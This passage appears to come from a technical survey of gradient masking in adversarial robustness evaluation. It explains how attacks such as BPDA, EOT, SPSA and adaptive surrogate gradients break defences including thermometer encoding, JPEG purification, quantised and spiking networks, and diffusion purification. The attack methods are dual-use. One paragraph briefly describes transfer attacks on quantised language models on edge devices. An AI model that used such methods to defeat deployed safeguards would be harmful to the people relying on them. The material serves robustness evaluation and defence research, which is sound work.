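Rounding this stand-in up gives the thermometer code (the paper's printed formula rounds down, which would give almost all zeros). At a pixel value of 0.66, the stand-in's first six entries fall from 0.56 to 0.06, whereas the true code has six ones. That difference would be a serious error on the forward pass, but the backward pass uses only the slope, which correctly reflects that a brighter pixel can only switch digits on.

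The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.031. The transferred examples came from a standard adversarially trained network without the encoding.

| Thermometer-encoded network | LS-PGA | Transfer attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 50% | Not reported | 0% |
| With adversarial training | 80% | 67% | 30% |

BPDA reduced the first network's accuracy to 1% even at ε = 0.015, so the encoding alone gave no measurable benefit over a standard model. In the designers' own evaluation of the second network, adversarial examples computed on another model lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which was already a warning sign of gradient masking.

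Its 30% accuracy is also well below the 47% that PGD training achieves without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack. Here masking made the adversarial training worse as well as inflating the measured robustness.

### JPEG and other image transformations

Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning an image before classification. Three were familiar: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction (to 3 bits, for example), and JPEG compression, which rounds the strengths of spatial patterns instead of pixel values. The other two were total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The best of these kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack in the original evaluation. Guo and colleagues did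 not succeed with a white-box attack, which they attributed to randomness that the attacker can't see.

Athalye and colleagues chose an attack for each of the five defences. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic, and BPDA defeated both with the identity function as its approximation of the transformation. Cropping required only averaging over random crops (EOT). The last two transformations are random and non-differentiable, so they required both methods together. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class every time. The ℓ2 limit on the perturbation is a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.005 in its summary of results.

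To test JPEG compression as a defence, Uesato and colleagues first computed PGD examples on an undefended ImageNet classifier, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and compressed them at quality 75. The classifier had 0% accuracy on the PGD examples without compression and 15% with it. They then attacked the complete defended model with SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Both attacks reduce accuracy to 0%, but these results don't show which is stronger, because the perturbation budgets use different norms and Athalye and colleagues report no separate result for JPEG. In practice, BPDA needs a plausible differentiable substitute for the non-differentiable component, and then uses one backward pass per step. SPSA needs no substitute, but Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimisers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

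They also give a reason to expect little robustness from non-differentiability alone. Replacing a model's softmax with a hard maximum, which returns only the winning class, makes the model non-differentiable. This removes the gradient, but the model still misclassifies every adversarial example that fooled it before.

### Quantised and binarised networks

The effect of rounding on a network's gradients depends on whether the weights or the activations are rounded. An attacker changes the image and treats the weights as constants, so a network with rounded weights is still an ordinary differentiable function of its input. Rounding the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, adds step functions that the gradient must pass through. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports results consistent with this account.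 Networks with quantised activations showed signs of masking, while those with only quantised weights did not show the same pattern.

Quantisation also weakened some black-box attacks. ZOO, which estimates derivatives from small differences in the scores, almost matched Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on full-precision networks but failed very often on fully quantised ones. The scores of a quantised network change in steps, so a small enough change to the input leaves them the same. SPSA did better, and on fully binarised models it beat BIM, a many-step version of FGSM. SPSA shifts all the pixels at once, which probably helps because some are likely to cross a threshold.

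Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation, restricting weights and activations to −1 and +1. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) identified two possible kinds of gradient masking in them. The first is the saturation also seen in distillation: one network's logits were about four times as large as those of its scaled or full-precision counterparts. The second, which is harder to overcome, is discontinuous gradients. In a small network, the paper also reported signs of a benefit not due to masking: the binary units acted as a regulariser and gave a decision boundary closer to the true one.

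Running more PGD does not solve the problem. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), binary networks kept higher accuracy than floating-point ones even after 20 random restarts. They passed the check for masking that increases the perturbation budget, but failed the checks that vary the number of steps and compare white-box with black-box attacks. As with distillation, the remedy was to rescale the logits before computing the loss, after which the attacks succeeded almost every time.

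*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) raises the same concern about language models on phones and other edge devices. It warns that heavy quantisation can hide gradients, and describes an attack computed on a full-precision copy and transferred to the quantised model. It also claims that such attacks are often more successful against quantised targets than against dense ones, because the copy's gradients roughly match the target's. That explains why the attacks transfer, but not why they would work better on quantised targets. The warning about hidden gradients matters less for models that round only their weights.

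### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, neurons communicate by pulses over several time steps. A neuron's membrane potential $V$ leaks away at a rate set by λ and grows with incoming spikes $s$, weighted by $W$:

$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + (1-\lambda)\, W s(t+1).$$

When a spiking neuron's membrane potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the potential resets to zero. Its output at each time step is therefore a step function of the potential. To train networks of these neurons, researchers replace the step function's derivative on the backward pass with a smooth bump around the threshold, known as a surrogate gradient. An attack that uses a surrogate gradient is an instance of BPDA.

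A common surrogate is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + (\pi \alpha u / 2)^2\right]},$$

where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and α sets the sharpness. With α = 2, the surrogate at $u = 1$ is still 9% of its peak. With α = 10, it is 0.4%. A sharp bump is closer to the true step but gives almost no gradient to most neurons, while a flat one reaches them all and misjudges which can actually flip.

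A surrogate gradient that is good for training a network is not necessarily good for attacking it. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) kept the forward pass unchanged, tried seven surrogates in the backward pass, and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success, although earlier work had found training much less sensitive to it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) therefore used an ensemble of surrogates in its attacks. One network had 26.51% accuracy under a rival attack called RGA and 19.65% under the ensemble.

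Attack success can vary greatly with the method used to approximate the gradient. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) introduced PDSG, a surrogate whose width varies with the spread of membrane potentials in the network under attack. On a spiking ImageNet model at ε = 8/255, PGD succeeded on 2.84% of images with RGA and on 100% with PDSG. Testing with RGA alone would have made a defenceless network look almost perfectly robust. The surrogate used in training already reached 99.89% on that model, so PDSG added little there. It made more difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where it raised success from 28.2% to 62.2%.

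The same team attacked networks that take binary input from event cameras. Each pixel is either 0 or 1, so small steps are impossible. Their attack uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, then flips each one to measure the actual change in the loss. It fooled a network on 82 of 100 test inputs with fewer than 800 flips each (0.24% of the input).

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, vary the surrogate's sharpness. Their method, ASSG, tracks how far each neuron's potential typically lies from its threshold during the attack, separately for each input and time step, and makes the surrogate as sharp as possible without the gradient vanishing. They paired it with SA-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and adaptive steps. The table gives SA-PGD success rates on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255,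 for the standard leaky neuron and the newer parallel spiking neuron.

| Backward pass | Leaky neuron | Parallel neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate from training | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| PDSG | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| HART | 79.5% | 43.4% |
| ASSG | 88.4% | 98.6% |

HART, an earlier method derived for one particular neuron model, worked well on the leaky neuron but badly on the parallel one. Much of ASSG's advantage comes from simple tuning. Wang and colleagues already reached 84.0% success on the leaky network by searching for the best single sharpness and keeping it fixed. HART slightly outperformed ASSG on networks that encode their input randomly.

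PDSG's ranking below the training surrogate contradicts the Peking team's results. Wang and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons stopped after ten PGD steps, which favours methods that raise the loss quickly at first. They ran 100 steps, but success was still rising slowly after 1,000, so even their figures understate the networks' vulnerability. Designers of spiking networks usually train against attacks that take five to ten steps with the training surrogate, so they may be repeating the mistake made with thermometer encoding.

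These results cast doubt on some claims of natural robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found undefended SEW-ResNet networks about as robust as several published defences, and attributed this to sparse input gradients. It checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking, but a gradient of normal size can still point in the wrong direction. ASSG defeated the leaky network, which belongs to the same family, on 88.4% of images even though that network was adversarially trained.

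A single change can also produce both real robustness and gradient masking. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from a network with 5.92% accuracy under FGSM and trains it to keep membrane potentials away from the firing threshold, which cuts the number of neurons near the threshold by 40%. Neurons further from the threshold are harder to flip, which is a real gain in robustness. But the surrogate gradient is also smaller there, so an attack using a fixed surrogate would overstate the gain.

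Odd results on spiking networks can have causes other than masking. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking object detector at ε = 8/255. Ten steps of PGD cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042, yet the detector still reported over 70% as many objects as before. APGD with 100 steps cut precision slightly less, to 0.056. A stronger attack with a weaker effect is a typical symptom of masking, but Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative. The loss supports their argument, because both attacks minimised the detector's total confidence rather than its precision, and APGD was far stronger by that measure, removing 89% of detections compared with PGD's 29%. The evidence comes from one model, and three other spiking detectors did not behave this way.

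### When no good stand-in exists

BPDA needs a smooth function whose slope resembles the average behaviour of the true layer. If the attacker can't find one, the attack fails whether or not the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues got their weakest BPDA result against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits. But they also showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged, so the attack's failure on the other 55% is weak evidence of robustness.

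Sometimes the attacker can use gradients from a related model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds that gradients are misleading for attackers when the network was trained by rules that don't backpropagate an error through all the layers. Its hybrid attack copies the trained weights into a second spiking network that allows surrogate gradients, and computes the perturbation there. This lies between BPDA and a transfer attack, since it uses the target's own weights with a different forward pass.

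Decision trees have even less to differentiate than spiking networks. A tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold and follows the branches to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Replacing each comparison with a smooth curve causes the same problem as in spiking networks, because a curve steep enough to match the comparison closely is almost flat away from the threshold. An attacker who has the tree can instead calculate a perturbation directly from its thresholds. Suppose a leaf with the wrong class requires pixel 17 to be above 120 and pixel 402 to be at most 60, and the image has 115 and 66. Raising the first by 6 and lowering the second by 6 reaches the leaf, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Checking every wrong leaf in this way finds the smallest successful perturbation exactly.

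An ensemble combines the outputs of its trees, so the attacker needs a combination of leaves whose conditions a single input can satisfy. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees. In 2016, Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly, and added a faster approximate method. They found that both boosted trees and random forests were extremely vulnerable on handwritten digits.

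Nearest-neighbour classifiers, the original example of a model without useful gradients, allow a similar approach. The classifier gives an image $x$ the label of the closest training image. For a training image $a$ of the right class and $b$ of a wrong one, $x$ is closer to $b$ in Euclidean distance when

$$2x \cdot (b - a) > \|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2.$$

The condition is linear in $x$, so for each $b$ the attacker can use a linear-programming solver to search for a point within the ℓ∞ budget that satisfies it for every $a$ of the correct class. On CIFAR-10 this takes up to 45,000 programs per test image, though it makes sense to try the closest wrong-class images first. If none of the programs has a solution, this proves that the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

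## Differentiable models with misleading gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when the model's gradients are nonzero and computed correctly. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but the attacker needs to find a point within ε of the image where the loss is high. If the loss curves sharply near the image, the slope there is little help in finding such a point.

### A short rise and a plateau

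Take a classifier with two classes, and suppose that only two pixel values matter for some photograph. The attacker changes them by $a$ and $b$, each by at most 8, and the loss is

$$L(a, b) = 0.3 + 0.2\,c(a) + 0.01\,b^2.$$

Here $c(a)$ equals $a$ between −1 and 1 and stays constant beyond those limits. The classifier makes an error when the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the true class then has a probability below one half.

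At the unaltered photograph, the derivative of the loss is 0.2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so FGSM moves $a$ to 8 and leaves $b$ unchanged. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.9 there, but the loss rises only for the first unit and then stays flat at 0.5, so the classifier is still correct. Moving $b$ to 8 instead gives a loss of 0.94, and the classifier mislabels the photograph. FGSM doesn't find this change because the loss is flat in $b$ near the photograph and gets steep only further out.

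PGD with a step size of 2 also fails if it starts at the photograph. After one step, $a$ is 2, both derivatives are zero, and the attack stops moving. From almost any other starting point, the derivative for $b$ is nonzero and PGD follows it to an error.

### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar shape in networks that had undergone one-step adversarial training. They plotted the loss of one such network, an Inception v3, along the sign of its own gradient and along the sign of the gradient of another Inception network whose adversarial examples fooled it. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the network's own gradient predicted the loss further away poorly.

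They also found that the one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Vanishing gradients can't explain this, because the average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

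Their remedy, R+FGSM, takes a small random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\right).$$

Like FGSM, the attack uses one gradient and stays within the same budget. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε and added the random step to their earlier one-step attack, which moves towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had useful gradients near the image, but not at the image itself, so the random step raised its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The transferred attack had reached 36.3%.

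A random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary Inception v3, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so an improvement alone doesn't prove masking. A comparison with a two-step attack is more revealing, because that attack spends the first half of its budget along the gradient instead of in a random direction. On the first adversarially trained network, the two-step attack caused errors on only 58.3% of images, fewer than the attack with a random step, so the gradient at the image was a worse first step than a random direction. On a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack caused more errors than the random-step attack, 41.6% compared with 37.5%.

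Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. The table gives error rates for networks trained on FGSM examples. The last column gives the error rate under the strongest FGSM attack transferred from an undefended network.

| Network | FGSM | R+FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B (convolutional), no input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
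| B, with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| C (convolutional, tanh units) | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D (fully connected) | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Both alternatives beat FGSM on every network except the one trained with input dropout, which deletes random pixels. Tramèr and colleagues think dropout helped by making the training attacks more varied. But dropout slowed training considerably and gave only marginal benefits on the other designs.

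### How training weakens the attack

As the first section explained, one-step adversarial training rewards curvature as well as robustness. In the two-pixel example, training lowers the loss at the point FGSM produces, $a = 8$ and $b = 0$. The network can achieve this with a narrow slope near the photograph that sends FGSM in a harmless direction. Training never uses $b = 8$, so it doesn't correct the error there.

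The network might instead have learned to recognise FGSM's perturbations, which would then be just as harmful to other models. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues transferred the perturbations to an undefended Inception v4. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused errors on 39.2% of images and those computed on the adversarially trained version on 31.1%, so adversarial training had made the perturbations themselves weaker.

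Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the adversarial examples used in training from other, fixed networks, so the network in training can't weaken those attacks by changing its own weights. With two such networks, Inception v3's highest error rate under a range of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. The method also reduced gradient masking, making the gradients useful enough that the two-step attack now beat the one with a random first step. But multi-step attacks on the network's own gradients remained about as effective as before, so the network was still not robust to an attacker who has the weights.

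Training directly against R+FGSM didn't solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained this way reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because FGSM needs only one gradient computation to prepare each training batch, while ten-step PGD needs ten. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that FGSM training could work with a random starting point if the other settings were right. It called the usual failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. Starting FGSM at the image itself or taking too large a step can trigger it, and some learning-rate schedules and longer training make it more likely. The paper's partial remedy is to test a small batch with PGD during training and stop when accuracy collapses.

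In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs, while training with ten-step PGD reached 50.48%. With a random start, FGSM training still fell short of PGD training at larger perturbation budgets. At ε = 16/255, it reached 22.24% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

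Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. One hypothesis is that it exposes the network to more varied perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues instead that it makes perturbations shorter, so the linear approximation is more accurate. Suppose each pixel starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by ε in the direction of its derivative, and returns to the budget's edge if it has gone too far. Half the pixels end at the edge, and the rest end anywhere between their original value and the edge. The mean squared change is

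$$\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2,$$

which makes the whole perturbation about 18% shorter than FGSM's in ℓ2 distance. In support of this explanation, the paper found that training with a random start also collapses if the step is too large.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery. It tested training without the random start, adding a few batches of PGD training whenever catastrophic overfitting appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas standard fast training with a random start collapsed after around 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, because shorter perturbations could delay a collapse that only a stronger attack can repair. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also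 found that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th epoch (one pass through the training data) to the 70th.

Catastrophic overfitting misleads only evaluators who rely on one-step attacks. PGD uses the same network's gradients at a series of points and succeeds on essentially every image, so a black-box attack is not needed to expose this kind of masking.

### TRADES and private training

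Masking can also arise in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that usually uses a multi-step attack. TRADES separates accuracy on clean images from the stability of the predictions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \right].$$

The second term penalises any change in the prediction within the budget, and β sets its weight. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. For some seeds, accuracy was much higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. This gap depended mainly on β, the batch size and the learning rate.

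To diagnose masking, the researchers measured how close PGD was to a local maximum when it stopped and how well its gradients agreed from step to step. Poor convergence and disagreement both indicate more masking. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that the same researchers proposed adding Gaussian noise as a remedy. Because the random seed alone can determine whether masking occurs, the results of a sound evaluation of one TRADES network may not hold for another trained the same way.

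Training for privacy can have the same effect, even though it involves no adversarial examples. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. The standard training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum norm $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. An earlier study found that PGD's success levelled off on some private networks and took this as a sign of robustness.

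Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger retested such networks on handwritten digits in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). On a network trained with σ = 2 and $C$ = 10, PGD at ε = 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps, short of 100% success. Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, fooled this private network on 98.3% of digits within an ℓ2 distance of 1, compared with 19.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed a perturbation of 0.29 to reach 100% success on the private network and 1.20 on the ordinary one. The private network was much less robust, although PGD's plateau had suggested the opposite.

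The private network had more zero gradients than the ordinary one, and its nonzero gradients were often very large. At the first dense layer, they ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the ordinary network. A second architecture trained with the same privacy settings showed no plateau under PGD, so the architecture also affects whether a plateau appears.

Boenisch and colleagues also found three settings that masked gradients more strongly. Carlini and Wagner's attack also gave the wrong ranking on these. It needed perturbations of 1.34 to 1.82, which made all three networks look more robust than the ordinary one, but Boundary Attack fooled them on 80.7% to 95.3% of digits within a distance of 1.

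### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network samples a class from its own probabilities or, half the time, guesses at random. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, and the loss is

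$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[a = y]\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $a$. A wrong guess changes nothing, and a correct one produces the usual cross-entropy update. With ten classes and probability $p$ on the true one, the network learns from an image with probability $0.5p + 0.05$. In effect, this is ordinary training that skips images at random, most often those the network finds difficult. It also ran for 2,000 epochs instead of 100.

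The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The last two columns show results with adversarial training. The transferred examples come from the ordinary network.

| Attack and budget | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary + adversarial | Reinforcement + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Transferred PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | – | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
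| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| AutoAttack's Square Attack stage, ε = 7.0 | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

The result for ℓ2 PGD is an outlier. At the same budget, adversarial examples generated on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy from 55.77% to 8.29%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning hides adversarial examples from the attack but does not remove them.

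The ℓ2 budget of 7 is also far above the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, it changes each by about 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 2 for a budget of 0.5. An ordinary network should have almost no accuracy left at 7, yet an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in residual networks, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation.

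The results for the six-layer network support this. If no value changes by more than 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48.$$

Every example the ℓ∞ attack found at 16/255 is therefore also allowed under an ℓ2 budget of 7. If both rows describe the same trained networks, the reinforcement-trained network's true accuracy at that budget is at most 4.18%, so ℓ2 PGD overstated it by more than 51 percentage points. ℓ2 PGD overstated the ordinary network's accuracy by at least 4.7 points.

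AutoAttack's figures can't be compared directly with PGD's. Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, but it is very unlikely to match PGD's, because the ordinary network scores 15.42% under AutoAttack's first attack and only 5.00% under plain PGD. The AutoAttack scores would fit an ℓ∞ budget of 7/255. The drop from 55.77% to 11.96% therefore doesn't measure Square Attack's advantage over PGD, though networks can still be compared fairly within the AutoAttack results.

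Better gradient-based attacks probably exposed most of the masking before Square Attack brought the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy down to 11.96%. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, and the reported accuracies are consistent with this because they never rise from one attack to the next. If the evaluation worked this way, three gradient-based attacks had already lowered accuracy to 13.73%, and Square Attack lowered it by less than 2 points more.

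Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to small and unstable gradients. On the reinforcement-trained network, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was around −0.2, compared with 0.8 on the ordinary one, so the attack kept reversing direction. They also prove a limit on how far PGD can raise the loss when gradients are small and steps cancel out. But the proof covers only the path PGD took, and an adversarial example can lie elsewhere. Unstable gradients may explain why an attack fails, but they do not measure robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, found similar gradient alignment in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

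Zou and colleagues nevertheless claim that the disruption becomes useful when combined with adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away from the images. The combination did better than ordinary adversarial training under every attack in the table, including transfer. This suggests some real gain on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that masking caused it. Masking gives no protection against transferred examples, because the attacker never uses the target's gradients. The longer training may be responsible, since the reinforcement-trained networks learned from adversarial examples for 20 times as many epochs.

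The advantage was also smaller on harder datasets. After all of AutoAttack's stages, the combined network led in accuracy, 15.14% to 13.95% on CIFAR-100 and 8.94% to 8.08% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class image set. This gain came with lower accuracy on clean images, which fell from 58.00% to 45.92% on ImageNet-100.

Both adversarially trained networks used TRADES with one-step FGSM examples at ε = 3/255, so the baseline was weak and the training risked masking gradients. Mądry and colleagues' larger PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 38.49% for the combined network. The two had about the same accuracy on clean images. Zou and colleagues did not test an attack designed for reinforcement-trained models, and they acknowledge that one might reveal further weaknesses.

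## Randomised defences and defences with long computations

Randomness and long computations are two causes of obfuscated gradients. Diffusion-based purification combines both, since it adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step.

### Averaging over the randomness

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$, before the classifier $f$. The attacker can't know the next draw, so the sensible aim is to raise the expected loss. If $T$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, and an average over $k$ draws approximates it:

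$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L(f(t(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

At each step of Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, backpropagates through each, averages the gradients and takes one PGD step.

If a derivative varies between draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ draws has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many backward passes. Suppose one pixel's derivative averages +1 with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise is roughly normal. PGD should raise this pixel by the full budget of 8. The table shows how often a step raises the pixel, and where the pixel ends up on average after many steps of size 2.

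| Draws per step | Standard error | Steps in the right direction | Average change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% | +3.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% | +6.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | +8.0 |

Smaller steps also help, because errors in successive steps partly cancel. With steps of 0.5 and one draw per step, the pixel would average +6.7. An attacker can therefore use the same computation for more draws per step or for more steps.

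Athalye and colleagues used EOT against stochastic activation pruning, which sets some of each layer's outputs to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. The defence's designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to fix a division by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. The formula above doesn't strictly apply, because the pruning probabilities depend on the image. The averaged gradient ignores that dependence but was accurate enough to break the defence.

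Randomness also complicates what counts as a successful attack, since an image may fool the model on one draw and not on another. Athalye and colleagues therefore recounted under a stricter rule, where an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong on all ten of ten draws. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

Random resizing and padding shows why the random draws should change during the attack. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width of up to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a larger attack "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to try every combination. EOT with fresh draws reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class on all ten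 draws.

Uesato and colleagues got a similar result by using one new combination per step. At a budget of 2/255, their attack reduced accuracy to about 1%, while an attack using a fixed set of 21 combinations reduced it to 36%. A perturbation optimised against 21 fixed combinations can depend on peculiarities of those 21 and fail on the rest.

### Defences that run an inner optimisation

Many purifiers search for a cleaner version of the image before classifying it. A simple one starts from the image and takes repeated gradient steps on some function $G$ that is low for natural images:

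$$u_{i+1} = u_i - \eta \, \nabla G(u_i).$$

Differentiating through one iteration multiplies the gradient by $I - \eta H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $G$. In a direction with curvature $h$, this scales the gradient by $1 - \eta h$. Over 100 iterations, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000 times. When a purifier converges well, small changes to the input all lead to the same output, so the gradient vanishes. But a slightly larger change may start the search in a region that leads to a different class.

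A change of variables avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h(z)$ whose outputs the purifier $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ instead of over pixels. This search needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator, and Athalye and colleagues searched over its inputs to find adversarial examples among its outputs. In practice, Defense-GAN's own search is imperfect and alters even these images, so the attack also needed BPDA.

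Two other attacks, both tried on PixelDefend, avoid differentiating through the loop. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns probabilities to images, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and considered an end-to-end gradient attack impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which skips the loop's derivative, and reduced accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system with SPSA and reduced accuracy from 75% to 10%.

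The starting figures differ because they come from different evaluations. The 75% is accuracy on FGSM examples transferred from an undefended network, while Uesato and colleagues tested their own version of PixelDefend, which searches by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel. The one-point gap between BPDA and SPSA therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger, though both left the defence with little robustness. SPSA also took a lot of computation because every query runs the full purification, and a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

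A defence that uses PixelCNN without the loop is easier to attack with gradients. Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector that rejects any image to which PixelCNN gives a low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting 1% of clean images. When they added PixelCNN's probability to the attack's loss and ran PGD again, the detector caught none of the new examples.

### Diffusion-based purification

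A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $n$,

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n,$$

where α sets how much of the image survives. It then applies the denoising network dozens of times and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the denoiser should return a natural-looking image of the same class. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that this argument assumes an accurate denoiser. The denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attack that follows gradients through the whole system can find inputs that make it produce images of the wrong class.

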